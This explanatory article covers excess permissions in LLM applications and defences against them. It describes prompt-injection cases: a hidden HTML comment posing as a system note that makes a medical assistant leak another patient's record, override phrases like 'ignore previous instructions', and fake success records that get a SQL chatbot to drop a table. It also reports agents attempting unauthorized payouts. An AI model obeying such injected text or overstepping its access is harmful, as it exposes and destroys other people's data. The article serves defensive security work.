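# Misconfigured privileges in LLM applications: how excess permissions break confidentiality and integrity

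## How an LLM application gets its permissions, and what can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text, and by itself it cannot open a file or change a database. An LLM application is the software that developers build around such a model, in which the model's output determines what a user sees or what action the software takes. Examples include a clinic's chatbot that looks up appointments and a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands. These applications need permissions to do their work. A permission is the right of an identity, whether a person's or a program's, to perform one operation (read, change, delete) on one object, such as a patient's record. Developers and administrators grant permissions when they set up the application, usually by giving it an account or a key, and they can easily grant too many. The application may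 then show people data they have no right to see, or change and delete data for people who lack permission to do so themselves.

Computer scientists knew the general problem decades before language models existed, and much of its vocabulary dates from the 1970s and 1980s. An ordinary program sends a database the queries specified in its source code, but an LLM application has a new component, a model that writes each request anew from text that may come from the developer, the user, or a document that a stranger wrote.

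### From a question to a database query

Suppose a patient types "When is my next appointment?" into a clinic's assistant. The application sends the model that message, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a function the model can ask the application to run, such as reading a record or sending an email, and the list gives each tool's name and the values it takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names the appointment-lookup tool and fills in patient number 4471. No data has been accessed yet. The application's own code then reads the call, connects to the database, runs the query and returns the result to the model, which either writes an answer for the patient or produces another tool call. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes the same division of work, in which the model passes data to the application and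 the application's code fetches the information or takes the action. An application that repeats this loop until it has completed a task is called an agent.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. According to the review, most of the trouble arises because a request may involve four different parties: the user who wants something, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request.

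To run its query, the application signs in to the database with whatever credentials the developer stored. Often these belong to a service account, an identity assigned to the software, with the same permissions no matter who is using it. The database verifies the account's password and confirms that the account may read the appointments table. The patient's number appears in the query only as a search term, so the database never checks who the patient is or what they may see.

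Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may have what it requests. In the clinic, the database does both correctly, but for the wrong party. A developer can change this by having the tool connect with user credentials, the sign-in details or tokens of the person using the application, so that the database applies that person's permissions. The tool may instead use maker credentials, the stored sign-in of whoever built the agent, which give everyone who talks to the agent its builder's access to the data. The conversation can look identical in all these set-ups.

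A service account can be acceptable if the system controls who may use it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a server between agents and company systems that identifies the person making a request, checks that they may use the service account, and only then attaches the account's credential to the call. It logs both identities. If a developer leaves out the permission check, anyone who can reach the agent can use the account. The check applies to the account as a whole, so a patient who may use the clinic's appointments account could still reach every appointment the account can read, unless something else narrows the query.

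A conventional web application can limit access by taking the patient number from the signed-in session, so the patient cannot choose it. In a tool call, the model supplies the number. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Stochastic Deputy* that the user does not choose such values directly and that they cannot be derived from the user's identity, because the model generates them from everything in its input, including retrieved documents. If the patient types "show me 4472 instead", or the model gets a digit wrong, the resulting call is still well formed and the service account still has permission to make it.

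### Confidentiality, integrity and two old principles

Data has confidentiality when only those entitled to read it do so. It has integrity when only those entitled to change or delete it do so, and only in permitted ways. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still cite, sorts violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use. The first two are breaches of confidentiality and integrity. Engineers now call the third a loss of availability, which means that people entitled to the data cannot get at it. Deleting a record without authorization damages both integrity and availability, because people entitled to read the record no longer can. Saltzer and Schroeder also note that the "intruder" in their definitions may be an otherwise legitimate user of the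 system, like the clinic's patient.

Two of the eight design principles in the same tutorial apply directly to LLM applications. The first, least privilege, requires every program and user to have only the privileges the job needs. The main reason given is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens any later investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. How narrow the privileges must be depends on what counts as the job. The clinic's assistant needs to read thousands of patients' records over a working day, but only one record while it answers one patient. A developer who applies least privilege to the application as a whole can therefore honestly conclude that the broad account is the minimum, even though it is thousands of times broader than any single request needs.

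Complete mediation is the rule that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. A shared service account does not provide one, because even if the database checks every query, the source it identifies is always the application. Their glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and as the unit of accountability. The service account is what they call a "protection group", a principal that several individuals may use. When ten thousand patients share one principal, the database's log shows the same name beside every read, and an investigator has to reconstruct from other records who made each request.

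### Hardy's compiler

The standard story about a program misusing borrowed authority comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, a systems architect, who called the story nearly true. He says the events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company whose customers ran their programs on its shared computers. Tymshare offered them a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX, and customers could name a file for its debugging output.

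Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX, its home directory. Customers' programs could not write there, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

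Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler was supposed to write its output to the file the customer named. It could not refuse all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse SYSX either, since somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A special rule for the billing file would leave every other sensitive file in the directory exposed, and somebody would have to extend the rule whenever a new one arrived. The code was correct until the staff added the licence. In present-day terms that is a configuration error, and a review of the compiler's source would not have found it.

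His diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from the staff, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it has more authority than its caller and is led to use that authority for the caller. The arrangement that makes this possible is called ambient authority. A program need only name an object and an operation, and the system allows the operation based on the program's general standing. Nothing in the request shows whom the program is acting for. The compiler's licence was ambient authority over SYSX, and the clinic's service account is ambient authority over the patient table.

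Tymshare first tried to patch the problem with a new system call that let a program "switch hats" to declare which authority it meant to use, but some applications needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and prove the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file. A customer without a ticket for the billing records could not have given them to the compiler as the output file.

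Baig and colleagues argue that an LLM makes a worse deputy than the compiler did. The compiler always wrote to the file the customer named, whereas a model given the same input twice may choose differently, so tests can only bound how often it goes wrong. The model also receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. They conclude that the classical remedies fail, because a deputy that holds several tickets and cannot reliably tell instructions from data may present the wrong ticket. This conclusion is a little too strong if it is meant to cover every use of capabilities. An application that holds only the current user's ticket cannot present the wrong one, however erratic the model is. Their own proposal comes close to this, since it does not let the model choose whose data to read.

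### Counting the excess

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn Hardy's story into a condition that one can test. They represent permissions as a set $R$ of ordered pairs, in which a pair means that its first member may access its second. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for a user and

$$(\text{user}, \text{target}) \notin R \quad\text{while}\quad (\text{agent}, \text{target}) \in R.$$

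In one example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the human-resources database, but the agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query.

Access is all or nothing in this notation, which is too coarse here. Someone who may read a record but not delete it counts as having access, so the condition, taken literally, would miss an agent that deletes the record at that person's request. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) refines this by defining the confused deputy over pairs of an object and a right. The user lacks the pair, the deputy holds it, and the deputy exercises it as a result of the user's request. A developer can check who holds which pairs before any request is sent.

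Let $P_u$ be the set of (operation, object) pairs that the user holds, and $P_a$ the set that the application holds. The excess is the set difference

$$P_a \setminus P_u,$$

that is, every pair the application has and the user lacks. The read pairs in it threaten confidentiality. The write and delete pairs threaten integrity, and the delete pairs threaten availability too.

In an example with invented numbers, a clinic keeps 10,000 patient records. A patient may read their own record but not update or delete it, and has no access to the others, so $P_u$ has one member. The assistant's service account may read, update and delete every record, so $P_a$ has 30,000 members. The excess is 29,999 pairs, of which 9,999 are reads of other people's records and 20,000 are updates or deletions, including two on the patient's own record. The next table shows how the excess changes when the developer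 removes different permissions from the account.

| What the account may do | Pairs held | Excess reads | Excess updates and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, update and delete all records | 30,000 | 9,999 | 20,000 |
| Read all records | 10,000 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Read, update and delete the patient's own record | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Read the patient's own record | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Making the account read-only removes two thirds of the pairs and every threat to integrity, but it does not improve confidentiality, because any patient can still read the other 9,999 files through the assistant. Confining the account to one patient's record prevents that exposure but leaves a small risk to integrity.

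The count measures exposure but is a poor measure of harm, since a single excess pair was enough for Hardy's customer to destroy the billing records. It also compares the agent's permissions with the user's, which may be far wider than the task requires. Suppose a user who manages a dozen hotels asks an agent about bookings at one of them. The user is entitled to access all twelve, so $P_a \setminus P_u$ may be empty even though the agent can access the other eleven. If $P_t$ is the set of pairs the task requires, the excess over the task is $P_a \setminus P_t$, and least privilege requires this set to be empty as well.

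Baig and colleagues tested this kind of situation in software that serves many client organizations, called tenants, from one system. The agents' tool took a tenant's identifier as one of its inputs, and the server checked that the signed-in user was entitled to access the tenant named in each call. In 41 trials, the researchers gave agents a plausible pretext for looking at a tenant outside the task. The agents made the out-of-scope request in 26 trials, and the server granted all 26. The check worked correctly, since the user was entitled to the data, but it did not test whether a request fell within the task's narrower limits, which existed only in the conversation.

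### How developers create it

Excess permissions do not always cause damage, and the classification in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* helps explain why. The entry comes from a list of ten leading risks for LLM applications published by a nonprofit, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Excessive agency ranked sixth in the 2025 list and ranks third in OWASP (2026). The 2025 entry traces the risk to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, alone or in combination.

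An LLM application has excessive functionality when its tools can do more than it needs. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository may install a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. A developer may also try out an extension, replace it with a better one, and forget to remove the old one. A tool meant to run one system command may fail to block others.

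Excessive permissions concern the account a tool uses. OWASP's two examples match the two directions in the table. The first is a tool that should only read data but connects to the database with an identity that can also insert, update and delete, so it can perform too many operations. The second is a tool that should open only the current user's documents but connects with a generic, highly privileged account that can open all users' files, so it can reach too many objects.

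An LLM application has excessive autonomy when it can take a drastic step without anyone confirming it. For example, an extension might delete a user's documents without asking first.

A harmful call succeeds only if a tool can express it, the account permits it, and nobody stops it. An account's right to delete may therefore be harmless for years while the only tool using the account runs one fixed read query. If a colleague then replaces that tool with one that accepts any database command, the model can immediately use every permission the account holds, although nobody has changed the account. Hardy's accident happened the other way round, when a permission changed and the code did not. Counting only what today's tools can do will therefore understate the risk, while counting everything the account can do may overstate the current risk.

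### What sets off a harmful call

Excess permissions can do damage without an attack. In Siu and colleagues' example, the employee asks for the salaries in plain words, perhaps without knowing that they are off limits. The model interprets the request correctly, and the tool works as its developer intended. This case is the closest to Hardy's and also the hardest to notice from the conversation, because the question, the query and the answer all look normal.

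The model may also make a mistake. OWASP lists invented or confused output among the common triggers and traces it to innocent but badly written prompts or a poorly performing model. For example, a user asks for an update to one record and the model fills in another record's number. The database would reject the call if the account were limited to the user's own record, but with a broad account the wrong patient's file changes and neither the user nor the application gets an error message.

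An attacker can deliberately misuse an application's permissions through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer who tells a customer-service agent to ignore its previous instructions and explain internal pricing algorithms that it has been ordered never to reveal. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a document. Their example is an agent that summarizes customer emails and reads one containing an instruction to send all customer data to an outside address.

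They count an instruction in outside content as an indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A recipe's instruction to bake at 350 degrees comes from an outsider, but an agent that a user has asked to follow the recipe should obey it. The distinction is sensible but hard for any filter to apply, because the filter has to judge what the task calls for. An authorization check is easier, because it only has to determine whether a given person may perform a given operation on a given object.

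With injection, the comparison should also use the permissions of the email's author, who is effectively giving the orders and usually has no permissions in the system. Everything in $P_a$ is then excess. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content gains the human user's authority. They point out that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions.

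In a scenario from OWASP, an application can leak data even though it has no more permissions than its user. A personal assistant has access to its owner's mailbox to summarize incoming mail, but the extension the developer chose can also send messages. An attacker's email causes the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The owner is allowed to both read and send that mail, so the assistant has no permission the owner lacks, but it doesn't need permission to send mail in order to summarize it. Sending is a write operation in the count above and should threaten integrity, but here it breaks confidentiality because it delivers the data to someone who could not have read it in the mailbox.

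## A medical assistant that could fetch any patient's record

By February 2026 the security company Quarkslab had built FailMed AI, a laboratory application that closely resembles the imaginary clinic assistant in the earlier examples, in order to break it. A patient signs in to a web page, sees some of their medical information on a dashboard, and can ask an assistant to explain a diagnosis or summarize their history. The assistant runs on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Quarkslab made the application vulnerable on purpose, so it isn't evidence of how common the flaw is, but readers can see exactly where the flaw is in the published code.

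The model has one tool, which takes a patient number and returns that patient's record from the database. The chat page accepts only signed-in users, and the server uses a session to track who is signed in. The vulnerable tool never checks the session, so the application authenticates users but doesn't check whether they are authorized to see the records they request. Because the tool can only read records, the flaw threatens only confidentiality.

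### Three attempts to read someone else's record

Quarkslab signed in as John Doe, patient 1. In the first test, the model's standing instructions described a helpful medical assistant with a record-lookup tool and did not limit whose records it could fetch. The tester asked for another patient's history by number, without using any trick. The assistant returned it, which its instructions did not forbid.

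Quarkslab then added a sentence to the instructions: "You can only access medical records for the currently logged-in patient." The same request now failed, but the function and the database had not changed. Only the model's compliance with the new sentence kept John Doe from getting patient 2's record. A developer who tested the application at this point might well miss this and conclude that the problem was gone. The instructions as Quarkslab printed them also don't specify which number belongs to the logged-in patient.

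For the third test, Quarkslab sent the assistant an HTML page that looked like a diabetes study. In a browser, the page shows a heading and one sentence about ten patients. Its source also contains a comment, which browsers do not display but the model received. The comment is a request for the full history of patient 2, disguised as a system note and supposedly needed to make the analysis accurate. The model called the tool with the number 2 and printed the record.

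This is indirect prompt injection, though here the person who sent the document also wanted the record. If a stranger had written the document and an innocent patient had uploaded it, patient 2's data would have appeared on the innocent patient's screen, and the stranger would have needed a further way to retrieve it. A dishonest patient is the more worrying attacker for an application like this one, and can rephrase and retry many times.

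Quarkslab shows a single successful run of the injection, on an old model. This establishes that the added sentence did not rule out the disclosure, but Quarkslab doesn't report how often such a comment works.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how well written instructions keep models from choosing forbidden tools. The experiment gave three models between 71 and 182 tools at a time, only some of which belonged to the agent's job, and 200 requests written to make a forbidden tool look like the best fit. In one request, a self-described chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent refund. Without instructions about which tools were allowed, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the instructions listed every permitted tool by name and forbade the rest, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1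 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. It fell to zero for all three when a proxy, a separate program between the models and the tools, removed the forbidden tools from the list and checked each call again before passing it on.

The three models were all small, and the experiment forced them to pick a tool, so they could not decline. The percentages will therefore not carry over to other models. The zero comes from the proxy, so it does not depend on which model is used.

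Even so, Uppala's proxy would not have protected patient 2. It controls which tools an agent may use, and John Doe's assistant was allowed to use its only tool, but the assistant lacked a check on the patient number.

### Two repairs, both in the tool

Quarkslab's own repairs leave the model and its instructions alone. In pseudocode:

```
# Repair 1: compare the number with the session's user
get_history(requested_id):
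    if requested_id != session.user_id:
        return "access denied"
    return fetch_record(session.user_id)

# Repair 2: remove the parameter
get_history():
    return fetch_record(session.user_id)
```

Once the tool was repaired, Quarkslab restored the first and weakest set of instructions and tried the injection again. The tool refused the request. This was a good test because the extra sentence, which the weak instructions lacked, could not have caused the refusal.

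The repairs hold whatever the model outputs, and it is easy to see why. Let $s$ be the patient number in the session and $m$ the number the model supplies. The first repair computes

$$f(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{record}(s) & \text{if } m = s \\ \text{denied} & \text{if } m \neq s \end{cases}$$

and the second computes $g(s) = \text{record}(s)$, in which $m$ does not appear. No value of $m$ makes either function return the record of anyone but $s$. An attacker who controlled the model completely could use this tool to provoke a refusal, or to fetch the patient's own record when nobody had asked for it, and that is all.

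The argument assumes that the sign-in code sets $s$ correctly, that the model cannot change it, and that there is no other route to the data. If a colleague later adds a second tool that searches records by name and forgets to include the comparison, records are exposed again, because the application can still read the whole database.

Removing the parameter is the better fix where it works, since it leaves less for a developer to get wrong. It does not work when one user, such as a parent with two children or a doctor with a list of patients, may see several records. In that case, the developer keeps the parameter and checks that the patient number is one this user may read. The check also lets the application log refusals, so an investigator can later see who tried what. FailMed AI's tool declares the patient number as text, so if the session stores it as an integer, Python treats the two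 as unequal and the check refuses everyone, which is inconvenient but exposes no records.

Neither repair was new. *How to pass run time values to tools*, a 2025 guide from LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building agents, warned that letting the model control the user ID may create a security risk. It showed developers how to remove the ID from the tool description the model receives and have the application's code supply it instead.

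### The same missing comparison at Meta

Meta accidentally released a flaw similar to the one Quarkslab planted. People locked out of their Instagram accounts could ask an AI-assisted support tool to email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not properly verify that the email address supplied matched the one on the account. Someone could therefore request a reset link for another person's account, receive it at their own address, and choose a new password. They could then sign in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

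Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for the trick spread on Telegram on May 31, and that attackers briefly defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account, among others, that weekend. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected in total and give April 17 as the start of the breach. The total may be somewhat high. Meta calls its Nebraska count an upper bound because some of the sign-ins may have been by the accounts' owners.

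The harm here went further than in the laboratory. Changing a stranger's password is a breach of integrity, and it made a breach of confidentiality possible because the accounts contained direct messages. Meta says the support tool worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate code path. That is a reasonable defense of the AI component, and it agrees with Quarkslab's diagnosis that the code failed to compare the requested value with a trusted one.

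### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers use a framework, a library of ready-made parts for building agents, instead of writing their own loop to receive and run tool calls. The framework's defaults therefore matter a great deal. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, an audit Mellafe Zuvic published in June 2026, covers three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph; LlamaIndex, which developers often use to connect models to documents; and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to a payment company's functions. Mellafe Zuvic examined specific versions of the public source code to see whether each framework checks, before running a call, that the call is allowed with the particular values the model has filled in.

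All three let the developer choose which tools the model can use, which the audit calls capability gating. By default, none of them provides a deterministic, fail-closed check of the concrete values in a call. A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same call under the same conditions, and a fail-closed check refuses the call if there is an error or a missing rule.

FailMed AI shows why offering a tool and authorizing a call are different decisions. A developer can decide before any conversation starts that the assistant should have a record-lookup tool. The decision about whether patient 1 may look up patient 2 has to wait until the model has written the call, because the call supplies the number 2. Frameworks also check each call against the tool's declared format, but this doesn't stop the lookup, because the format only requires the patient number to be text, and both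 "1" and "2" are text.

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic sent an unauthorized payout to a mock payment system through LangChain's default setup. The payout succeeded, but adding a per-call check blocked the same call. A companion demonstration covered LlamaIndex.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar result by a different method. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, so the outcome could not depend on a model being fooled, and calls outside the agent's assigned scope still executed. They also inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorization there either. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells an access-control layer for agents, but an outsider can easily rerun their LangGraph test. Their work overlaps with the June audit only on LangChain and LangGraph. In November 2026,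 *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* still cited the June audit on framework defaults but did not repeat the inspection.

For the audit, Mellafe Zuvic read only public code, did not examine the internals of Stripe's remote server, and attacked no live service. He presents the findings as candidates for hardening and does not assert a vulnerability in any of the products. Developers who use these frameworks can add the missing check themselves. LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes hooks that run around every tool call, where the check could go. LangChain's *Runtime* shows a tool that takes the user's ID from data the application supplies, which amounts to Quarkslab's second repair. The "auth_gate" example on the same page only stops users who have not signed in, and only when the agent runs on LangChain's own server. It would not have helped in FailMed AI, because John Doe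 had signed in.

A framework cannot supply the rule that patient 1 may not read patient 2's record, because that rule belongs to the clinic. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system. A framework could, however, block a tool from running until the developer has written an access rule for it, even one that allows everyone access. This would irritate people building their first demonstration, but leaving a tool open to everyone would then be a deliberate choice rather than an omission.

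A comparison also requires a user identity that the system can trust, which many deployed systems lack. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which more than 40% offered their tools without authentication.

### Whether better models remove the problem

A current flagship model would probably ignore the comment in Quarkslab's web page, and there is evidence that the wider problem may partly fade as models improve. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models and recorded how often each attempted an unauthorized call. The mean rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models, of the kind suited to large volumes of routine traffic, and about two thirds lower, at 0.189, for 15 flagships. Some flagships were near zero.

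These rates count attempts, which become breaches only if the application runs the call and an account permits it. The figure of 0.603 therefore indicates how often, under test conditions, preventing a breach would depend entirely on defenses outside the model, not the share of cheaper deployments that attackers could breach. Mellafe Zuvic also infers from the cheaper models' price and suitability that companies use them in such roles.

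Later flagship models have improved further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, they never succeeded when two layers of protective software were switched on, one that scans incoming content and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without those layers, the success rate was 3.7%, and Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5 did better, at 0.93%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. In its public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and attacks succeeded against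 every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

OpenAI has pushed one such rate lower still. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents an automated attacker that the company trains against its own models, and according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of its direct injections. That is one in 2,000, which is impressive until one considers that an attacker can automate the attempts. If each of 2,000 attempts had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success would be

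$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{2000} \approx 0.63.$$

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure can do better on the next attempt. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) attacked an email assistant that fell for fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks. An automated attacker that could revise its claims about the situation succeeded 96.7% of the time. GPT-Red rehearsed in simulation before attacking a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it met all three of its goals, one of which was to cancel another customer's order. An order system could prevent that without a more capable model by comparing the requester's customer number with the one on the order.

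*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, reports that as of November 2026 attacks still succeed on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this type without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. If the agent believes such claims, attackers will make them falsely, but if it ignores them, it will turn down honest employees. The argument applies to rules in code as well as rules in a prompt, but only when the agent has no way to verify the claim. If department heads record their approvals in a system, code can check for the approval there. The medical assistant doesn't face this problem because the session contains everything the check needs.

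### Checking every call

Per-call authorization generalizes Quarkslab's comparison to any tool. A piece of code outside the model receives each proposed call, compares it with a policy, and either runs it or refuses. Mellafe Zuvic's version, ScopeGate, has five stages and is designed mainly with payments in mind. In outline:

```
decide(call, session, policy):
    if call.tool not in policy.tools(session):       deny  # scope
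    if call.target not in policy.targets(session):   deny  # authorization
    if call moves money:
        if call.amount is not a valid number
           within policy.ceiling:                    deny  # money ceiling
        if call.key is missing or already used:      deny  # idempotency
    if an explicit rule covers this call:            allow
    deny                                                   # default
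```

The scope stage checks whether this agent may use this tool at all, as do capability gating and Uppala's proxy. The authorization stage checks the values in the call. In one of the audit's scenarios, the policy listed a single verified merchant account, and this stage blocked the model's attempt to pay a different one. For FailMed AI, the target would be the patient number, and the permitted set would contain only the number in the session.

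The money ceiling limits how much a mistaken or hijacked model can pay, even to a permitted recipient. A rule that only refuses amounts above the ceiling would let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because a test of whether NaN is greater than a number always comes out false. ScopeGate rejects NaN at this stage. Idempotency means that repeating a request has no further effect. Each payment needs a unique key so that the system can recognize when an agent retries after a lost reply and avoid paying twice. Default deny refuses anything that no rule explicitly allows, including new tools for which a developer forgot to write a rule.

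Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 prepared ways around the gate, such as altered tool names, values of the wrong type and odd amounts of money. None worked. An attacking model, GLM-5.2, then had 40 rounds to adapt. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which the gate refused, along with nine malformed outputs and two harmless calls that the gate allowed. In a simulated payment service, two other models received a message resembling an ordinary update from a finance department. Both were deceived and attempted the fraudulent payout in all ten trials, but the gate stopped every attempt. This result is a strong reason to distinguish attempts from breaches.

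The evidence that the gate allows legitimate calls is much weaker. The main benign test had ten trials, five with each of two models, and the gate refused no legitimate call. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still pass all ten trials about 6% of the time. In a separate probe, the gate allowed all four authorized actions, which adds little evidence. Uppala's benign test was larger, with 140 permitted requests for each model, and the proxy refused none of the permitted calls that the models attempted. But that proxy checks tools, not values, and the models often failed to make the right call. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer than a fifth of the requests with or without the proxy. How often a value check would disrupt work in a busy clinic or accounts department has not been measured.

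Checking each call adds little delay. Dantuluri and Sundi's checking program takes about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision, while a model's reply takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. The harder part is writing the rules and keeping them current, and cloud companies now sell help with this. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* says that authorization through prompts alone is insufficient, and describes a gateway whose rules can refer to the user's verified identity, a patient ID and the values in the call. The gateway also has a mode that records what the rules would have refused without refusing it. This is useful for testing, but if a developer forgets to switch it off, the gateway will log forbidden calls and still let them through.

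### Who writes the policy

A gate can be trusted only if the model cannot influence its policy. Suppose the assistant that pays merchants also has a tool for adding accounts to the verified list. An injected instruction could make the model add the attacker's account and then pay it, and the gate would approve the payment because the account is on the list. The clinic's check would fail in the same way if it took the user's number from the conversation instead of the session. ScopeGate follows the strict form of this rule, in which no model output may become policy.

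Other designers let a model draft the permissions, because people writing a policy in advance cannot anticipate every task. *ToolFence* (2026) has a separate model do this for each task. That model sees only the signed-in user's request and the tool descriptions, never an email or a web page, so instructions injected into either cannot reach it. The resulting contract fixes the exact value of each sensitive part of a call, for a single use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Progent, a system that lets a model draft and update the rules but uses a logic solver to detect any change that would widen the agent's privileges. Such changes need approval.

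Unlike a fixed policy, rules drafted from the user's request can confine an agent to one hotel when its user manages twelve. But this approach assumes that the user is honest. Quarkslab's first test involved no poisoned document. John Doe himself, properly signed in, requested another patient's record. Rules based on that request alone would authorize the disclosure, so the tool would still have to compare the patient number with the session.

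## Database chatbots that connect with full rights

In FailMed AI, a developer had written the database query in advance and the model filled in one blank, so the code had only one value to check. In many database chatbots, the model writes the whole query. A visitor asks a question in English, the model translates it into SQL (Structured Query Language, which programs use to read and change most business databases), and the application runs whatever query the model produces. The query can name any table and any number of rows, so there is no single patient number for the code to compare with the session. Unless the developer adds another limit, the query is restricted only by the permissions of the chatbot's database account.

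### How a question becomes SQL

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) traced how an early version of the agent toolkit LangChain handled questions, then attacked a test application built with it. The application was a job advertisement website with one table of users and one of job postings. They ran the experiments in 2023, and a software engineering conference published the work in 2025 under a new title.

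Suppose a visitor asks the site's chatbot for the five best-paid jobs in London. LangChain puts the question into a template along with a list of the database's tables and columns. The template instructs the model to act as an expert in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. The model replies with a query such as this:

```sql
SELECT title, salary
FROM job_postings
WHERE location = 'London'
ORDER BY salary DESC
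LIMIT 5;
```

LangChain stops the model at this point because the model would otherwise invent the results. LangChain then runs the query, adds the real rows to the text and calls the model again to turn them into an answer. This version, which LangChain called a chain, runs one query per question, while an agent version can run several.

The SQL command SELECT only reads data, but the same connection can also carry commands that add rows (INSERT), change them (UPDATE), remove them (DELETE) or remove an entire table (DROP). The database runs a command only if the account that sent it has permission. The study's sample code, about nine lines long, signs in as "postgres", the usual name for a PostgreSQL administrator. The test site's connection could also use every table and run any statement. A developer could copy such code and give a public chatbot an administrator's permissions without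 noticing that they had a choice.

Web developers have long dealt with a related attack, SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a form and the program pastes it directly into a query. The standard defense is to write the query in advance and send the visitor's text separately, as a value that the database never treats as a command. This defense doesn't apply when a model writes the query, because the query isn't written in advance.

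### Reading and deleting through the chatbot

Pedro and colleagues first tested LangChain's unmodified template with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, running each attack 30 times. The chatbot deleted the table of users in every run when asked to. When asked in plain English to change another user's phone number, the model wrote the UPDATE statement itself. It also printed the whole table of users on request, including email addresses and phone numbers. These requests required no trickery because the template had no rule against them.

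The researchers then added written prohibitions. One told the model to run only SELECT and refuse any request for a change. This stopped an attack that simply told the model to ignore its instructions, but it failed when the attacker's message included a fake record showing that the same command had already succeeded. The model continued the pattern and deleted the table.

The other prohibition gave the model the signed-in user's number and barred it from returning results about anyone else. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a row whose user number was both 1 and 2. No row can satisfy that, so the database returned nothing. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the requirement that the number be 1 and returned the address. The application had a record of who had signed in but relied on the model to apply the rule.

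Both bypasses worked in all 30 runs, on the chain and on the agent. The researchers had set the model to vary its output as little as possible, so the runs were nearly identical and don't show how many other wordings would succeed. But an attacker needs only one wording that works, and the researchers know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input.

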